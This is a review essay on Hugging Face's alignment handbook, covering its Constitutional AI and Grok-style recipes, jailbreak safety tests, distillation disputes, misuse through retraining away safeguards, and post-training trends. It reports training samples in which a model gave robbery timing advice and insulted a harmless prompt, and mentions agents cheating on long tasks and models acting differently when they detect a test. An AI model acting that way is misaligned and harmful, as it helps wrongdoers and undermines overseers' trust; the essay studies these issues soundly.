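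The team split the dataset of about 42,600 prompts in half. In the SFT half, the model learns to imitate the revised answers. In the preference half, the revised answer is labeled as chosen and the original as rejected. No judge compares the two, so the label's accuracy depends on the quality of the revision. Hugging Face acknowledges that the self-criticism sometimes misses a harmful answer, so DPO may reward the model for an answer that is still harmful.

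The team then trained the Mistral 7B base model on UltraChat mixed with different amounts of the new data to see whether safety training would make the model less helpful. It didn't on MT-Bench, where adding 15% of the constitutional data raised the SFT model's score from about 6.25 to 6.38, and adding more raised it further. (The post gives that 15% as about 32,000 examples, but the SFT half of the new data has only 21,300, so the correct figure is probably 3,200.) Hugging Face suspects that the gain came from imitating Mistral 7B Instruct, a strong model, and not from the principles. Scores after DPO varied more, with no sign of a significant loss.

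The team tested safety with ten harmful prompts that were not in the training data, counting how often each model avoided an undesirable answer. They repeated the test with a system prompt meant to encourage safe behaviour, with a well-known jailbreak (a prompt meant to make the model ignore its rules), and with both. The "Grok-style" models in the table are a later variant.

| Model | No extra prompt | Safety prompt | Jailbreak | Both |
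|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, SFT and DPO | 5/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Constitutional AI, SFT only | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Constitutional AI, SFT and DPO | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Grok-style, SFT only | 9/10 | 10/10 | 7/10 | 8/10 |
| Grok-style, SFT and DPO | 10/10 | 10/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 |

The improvement without a jailbreak is large enough to be credible even with ten prompts. The improvement under the jailbreak, from one to five, is less certain (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.14). DPO made no difference to the standard constitutional model in any of the four conditions, so nearly all the visible benefit came from SFT on revised answers.

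Hugging Face fairly calls this a "vibes based evaluation". A model that refused every request would score 10/10, and the team did not test whether theirs had started to refuse reasonable ones. MT-Bench wouldn't reveal that, since most of its questions are innocuous. A user also later complained that they could not match the published MT-Bench scores. For these reasons, the recipe is better evidence that the method runs on a small open model than that it makes one safe.

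### The Grok-style variant

To show that users could change the principles, the team rewrote two of them so that the model would refuse bad requests with sarcasm or humour, like xAI's chatbot Grok. The resulting models resisted the jailbreak better than the standard ones. Here DPO did seem to help, as the model trained with it resisted 9 of 10 prompts, compared with 7 of 10 for SFT alone, but a difference of two prompts is weak evidence.

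Hugging Face recommends the SFT version even though the DPO model had the best safety scores. Further testing showed that the DPO model was over-trained and too snarky, problems the safety scores didn't reflect.

The published samples of the training data also show that a change of tone can interfere with the original purpose. In one sample, a user asks whether morning or night is better for robbing a convenience store, and the model mocks the user, then recommends night because fewer people are around. In another, the model responds to the harmless prompt "Hispanic Word of the Day" with an insult. The method is attractive because it doesn't need a human reviewer, but a reviewer would have caught both responses.

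### Who uses the handbook?

Many researchers cite the Zephyr paper without using the handbook, so citations are a poor measure of the handbook's use. Gorbatovski and colleagues are a borderline case because they cite the paper for their general set-up and use the same two datasets, but chose their own batch size and learning rates. Saeidi and colleagues relied more directly on Hugging Face's work, starting from its trained SFT model and using TRL.

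When EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, added SFT, DPO and KTO to GPT-NeoX, its library for training large models, it took the hyperparameters from the handbook's Zephyr recipe. EleutherAI considers TRL, the software underneath the recipe, inefficient for large-scale training and built its own alternative, so in this case the recipe was useful without TRL.

HarmBench, a 2024 paper that introduced a benchmark of how well chat models resist harmful requests, also built on the handbook's code to train a more robust version of Zephyr. The new model withstood the type of attack used in its training much better than Meta's Llama 2 chat models did, but it scored lower than the original Zephyr on MT-Bench.

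## How much are open alignment recipes worth?

The best argument for open recipes is how little people managed to do with DPO before they had one. Rafailov and colleagues published the method, including its full loss function, in May 2023. Yet Lambert recalls that most open "aligned" models were still just SFT models, and that people didn't find data and settings that made DPO work until about the autumn. Zephyr and Tülu 2 then "opened the floodgates of post-training research".

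Open recipes supply routine details that had been missing, such as a workable learning rate. If the first team to find one keeps it private, every other team has to repeat the search. A published recipe lets a sceptic start from a run that works and change one thing at a time.

Lambert co-wrote the handbook and worked on both models, so he is not neutral. Somebody else would probably have found the right settings within months. Groups with no stake in the project provide better evidence. Meng and colleagues used the Zephyr pipeline as their baseline, and EleutherAI copied its hyperparameters into a different library. This supports the more modest claim that the recipe saved other researchers time and gave them a common point of comparison.

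### Helpfulness without safety

The Zephyr recipe makes a model helpful, even to people who want to do harm. When Tunstall and colleagues asked for a scam text message, both the SFT model and the DPO model wrote one that requested bank details. The DPO model added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes. They published these examples and thought adding adversarial prompts to the DPO data would probably help. They had left safety out partly because suitable synthetic data is harder to get from publicly available models.

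DPO can teach safety as well as helpfulness. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* (2024) describes the usual approach. For a request the model should decline, the refusal is the chosen answer and compliance is the rejected one. For an innocent request that only sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, compliance is the chosen answer. The handbook's Constitutional AI recipe targets the first kind of request. The objection is therefore fair to Zephyr and only slightly unfair to the handbook as a whole, because just one of its nine releases deals with safety and the evidence for it is thin.

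Some alignment researchers doubt that this kind of work reduces serious risk even when it succeeds. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended RLHF research in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that researchers need to build the basic solution before they can study its failures, and that more ambitious proposals use the same ingredients. Some also worry that RLHF speeds up dangerous AI by making it more profitable, but Christiano thought that imitation learning worked nearly as well and that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line".

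A commenter disagreed, crediting RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and guessing that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano replied that the free chat interface mattered more than RLHF, and that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. They ended up closer to agreement, with Christiano accepting that ChatGPT might have raised total AI investment by 2–5% and guessing that not releasing it would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.

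Another reply was that Christiano's work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if it was going to happen, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

The acceleration argument is much weaker when applied to the handbook. The leading companies were already using RLHF when Hugging Face opened the repository, so recipes for 7B models are unlikely to have sped them up. The same fact limits the safety benefit, which depends on what researchers do with the recipes. Christiano also warned against treating all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment, and wanted such research to address an important failure. HarmBench meets that standard because it used the handbook to train a model that resists attacks, but a recipe for a coding assistant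 does not.

### Learning from stronger models

Both stages of Zephyr's training relied on OpenAI's models, so Zephyr and models like it may pick up the style of OpenAI's models without their abilities. In 2023 there was good evidence for this. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the imitators did no better than their base models on tests of knowledge and coding, and more imitation data didn't help.

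The one exception was that training on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers about Wikipedia facts brought a model's accuracy on such questions close to ChatGPT's. Imitation could transfer a narrow skill, but the researchers recommended building better base models to improve general ability. Zephyr partly followed that advice by starting from Mistral 7B.

The study covered only SFT, and preference training depends less on a strong teacher. In the first experiment of *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed stronger models' answers from UltraFeedback, leaving only answers from models weaker than the ones they were training. SFT on the best remaining answers cut Llama 3.1 8B's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same answers, paired with worse ones, raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. The Zephyr team's earlier comparison of SFT and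 DPO on UltraFeedback had also favored DPO.

They then tried to replace the preference data of Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's 2024 open recipe. Its developers had collected answers from a pool of strong models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues instead used two small models and always marked the larger one's answer as chosen. They trained the same 8B SFT model on each dataset and averaged each resulting model's scores on eleven benchmarks.

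| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's data, scored by GPT-4o | several strong models | 63.0 |

The best weak dataset matched the expensive one, and in every case the student scored well above the model whose answers it was trained to prefer. A program can check the answers on most of these benchmarks, so a GPT judge's preferences can't explain the result.

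Geng and colleagues also prove a version of this for a much simpler case, in which a linear classifier learns to prefer one teacher's labels to another's. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine similarity between a classifier and the correct one, so that 1 is perfect. With enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, the student very probably improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N$$

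Here $\alpha_0$ belongs to the student, $\alpha_c$ to the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ to the worse one. $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. If the three values are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the student is right about 80% of the time and the teachers about 67% and 60%. The left side is then 0.2 × 0.36, or 0.072, so training helps as long as $N$ is below 0.09. Unrelated errors rarely line up in high dimensions, so $N$ is usually close to zero. Training can therefore help even when both teachers are worse than the student, as long as one teacher is sufficiently better than the other.

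Open recipes still depend on stronger models to some extent, because the SFT model in the table had already learned from human and GPT-4o answers. A gap between paired answers also isn't always enough. Pairing a 72B model's answers with those of a 32B or 14B model left the student worse than before. The researchers suspect that DPO was making both answers less likely when both were better than anything the student could write.

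It is now normal to rely on other models for SFT data. Lambert thinks synthetic data has "largely won" there because distillation beats most human writers at scale, but calls the evidence on preference data mixed. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that this year's frontier models also widely use distillation.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation has also become a diplomatic issue. In September 2026, US authorities accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and OpenAI made a similar allegation against the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). In a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the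 gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique.

Distillation isn't illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. This has been a problem for open recipes from the start. In 2024 Interconnects wrote that training on such output technically broke the providers' terms, but that open alignment work had relied on it for more than a year.

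*The distillation panic* (Lambert, Interconnects, 2026) separates distillation as a training method from the ways some companies get their data, such as jailbreaking an API or using false identities. Lambert wants to stop the abuse but fears that rules against distillation in general would mainly hurt Western academics and small companies. Lambert again has an interest, and discloses it, because the Allen Institute's Olmo models also learned from a mix of open and closed models. The distinction still seems right, since a university that trains a 7B model on an old public dataset is doing something quite different from a company that evades access controls.

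The dependence may also be weakening. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models* that distillation contributes less as reinforcement learning contributes more, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. If so, a new recipe could use open-weight teachers, which would also make it easier to check. With Zephyr, outsiders can repeat the training, but they can't regenerate the data unless OpenAI keeps the original models available.

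### Training in harmful aims

The handbook's tools can train a model towards good or bad behaviour, depending on the data. In a deliberately trivial test, Geng and colleagues used a model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81. When they swapped the labels, it averaged about one. The same code would strengthen a preference for deceptive or abusive answers if the dataset marked them as chosen.

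Hugging Face's Constitutional AI post showed how readily Mistral 7B Instruct answered bad requests and acknowledged that the model had some potential for misuse, giving "personalised scam systems" as an example. The team's answer was to teach more people how to add safeguards. But users choose the principles, as the Grok-style variant showed, and they can choose bad ones.

A recipe gives very little help to someone who wants to misuse a model like Zephyr, because Zephyr wrote the scam message without any harmful training. A recipe is more useful for removing safeguards from a model that has them, but that also requires the weights, some data and a GPU. DPO and TRL were both public before the handbook, so withholding it would have done little more than make such a person spend some extra time on tuning.

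Most published arguments about openness concern weights rather than training methods. The LessWrong essay *AI researchers and executives continue to underestimate the…* argues against open weights on the grounds that nearly all the defences proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assume bad actors can't get the weights. That concern extends to training code, since safeguards trained into open weights last only until somebody retrains the model.

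On the other side, Uren (2026) argued in a cybersecurity newsletter in June that freely available models had already closed much of the gap, so limiting access to the best closed ones was beside the point. Writing in *Interconnects* in April, Lambert called the backlash against open weights misguided and warned that broad restrictions could weaken cyber defence. Lambert may have become less confident since then, publishing a post headed "Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?" after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October.

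In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi supports openness for reasons that also apply to methods, including academic research and less concentrated power, but thinks that participants' interests largely drive the debate. Hugging Face has such an interest because its business depends on people sharing models. Still, the case for publishing methods is stronger than the case for publishing weights. A capable model immediately gives its user new abilities, while a DPO recipe mostly adjusts how a model uses abilities it already has. Defenders also need the recipe to test safeguards.

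### How far the frontier has moved

A more damaging criticism, at least for anyone studying current systems, is that the handbook's methods are old. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces how the standard recipe has changed. The table adds entries for Zephyr and the handbook's coverage to that history.

| Period | Typical recipe | Example | Covered by the handbook? |
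|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | SFT, reward model, PPO | InstructGPT | SFT only |
| Late 2023 | SFT, DPO | Zephyr | Yes |
| 2024 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Tülu 3 | First two stages |
| 2025 | Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | No |
| 2026 | Specialist models merged into one | MiMo-V2-Flash | No |

A checkable reward comes from a program instead of a reward model. The program might compare a maths answer with the known solution or run tests on code. The model tries a problem many times and learns from the attempts that pass. DeepSeek centred R1's training on this method but kept some SFT.

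In the 2026 approach, developers first train separate specialists, for example in maths and coding. A single student model then writes its own answers and learns from the specialists' assessment of them. This is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi introduced it with MiMo-V2-Flash, and DeepSeek also uses it for V4. Lambert notes that Microsoft instead runs several rounds of reinforcement learning for MAI-Thinking-1 and combines the results through SFT.

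All this takes far more computing power than DPO. In November 2026 Lambert said that complete frontier post-training was "rapidly becoming less accessible", as pretraining had been in early 2023. Lambert cited estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute spent on post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55% between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%. These are shares of a growing total, and the figures for the later quarters are projections.

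The length of the tasks explains part of the cost. Across a million attempts from one day of a Microsoft training run, the median software-engineering attempt took 249 turns and 93 minutes, which can be longer than an entire DPO run for a 7B model.

Lambert had been more hopeful before. Early in 2025, Interconnects' *The state of post training 2025* saw cause for optimism about open replications of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Open projects have since justified some of that optimism:

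- **Tülu 3** is an open recipe for 8B and 70B models that goes on from DPO to checkable rewards. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, credit the open recipes of 2024 with formalising that sequence.
- **Open-R1** is Hugging Face's attempt, begun in January 2025, to rebuild DeepSeek R1 in the open. By May it had finished the first of three planned steps, training a 7B model on R1's answers. The other two involved reinforcement learning.
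- **Olmo 3**, which the Allen Institute released in late 2025, put Geng's finding about weak answers to use in a full pipeline.
- **TRL** has a trainer for GRPO, the algorithm behind R1's reinforcement learning, so the code is available even though the handbook has no recipe for it.

The handbook has also moved on somewhat since 2023. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) reports that the team behind SmolLM3, the handbook's most recent recipe, arrived at a preference-data setup similar to Olmo 3's. Outsiders can therefore still run each of the main stages on a small model, but not at anything like the scale of the leading companies. Lambert thinks changing this would take a lot of funding and commitment.

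### What small models can and cannot answer

Small recipes are well suited to studying how a training method works, such as whether DPO makes chosen answers less likely, how mislabelled pairs affect training, or whether training on refusals makes a model decline harmless requests. These experiments need many runs with one change each, which is affordable for a 7B model but very expensive for a frontier model. According to Turing Post, Lambert sees roughly this role for open models, expecting that they will never catch up with closed ones but will be the "engine" of the next ten years of AI research.

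Even these answers may not hold for larger models. Gorbatovski and colleagues found differences between types of preference loss at 7B and 8B that were absent at 3B, and the Zephyr team never tested its recipe on a 70B model.

Results for one stage can also mislead about the whole pipeline. The Olmo 3 team found that one SFT model could be worse than another but end up much better after DPO. The team also ran into problems that researchers had barely studied, including models that introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

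Other questions can't be studied in a small chat model because the behaviour doesn't occur in it. A 7B model trained on single answers can't show whether an agent will cheat during a task that lasts hours, or whether a very capable model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Researchers can build simplified versions of these problems, but they then have to argue that those versions keep the features that matter.

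Geng's work falls in between. Geng and colleagues raise the possibility, for future work, that if a model can learn from answers weaker than its own, people might be able to guide systems that surpass them. Their benchmarks had known answers, so they could check that the student had improved. With a system that outperforms its evaluators, people would have to judge which of two answers was better without that check, and experiments on an 8B model can't show how often they would be right.
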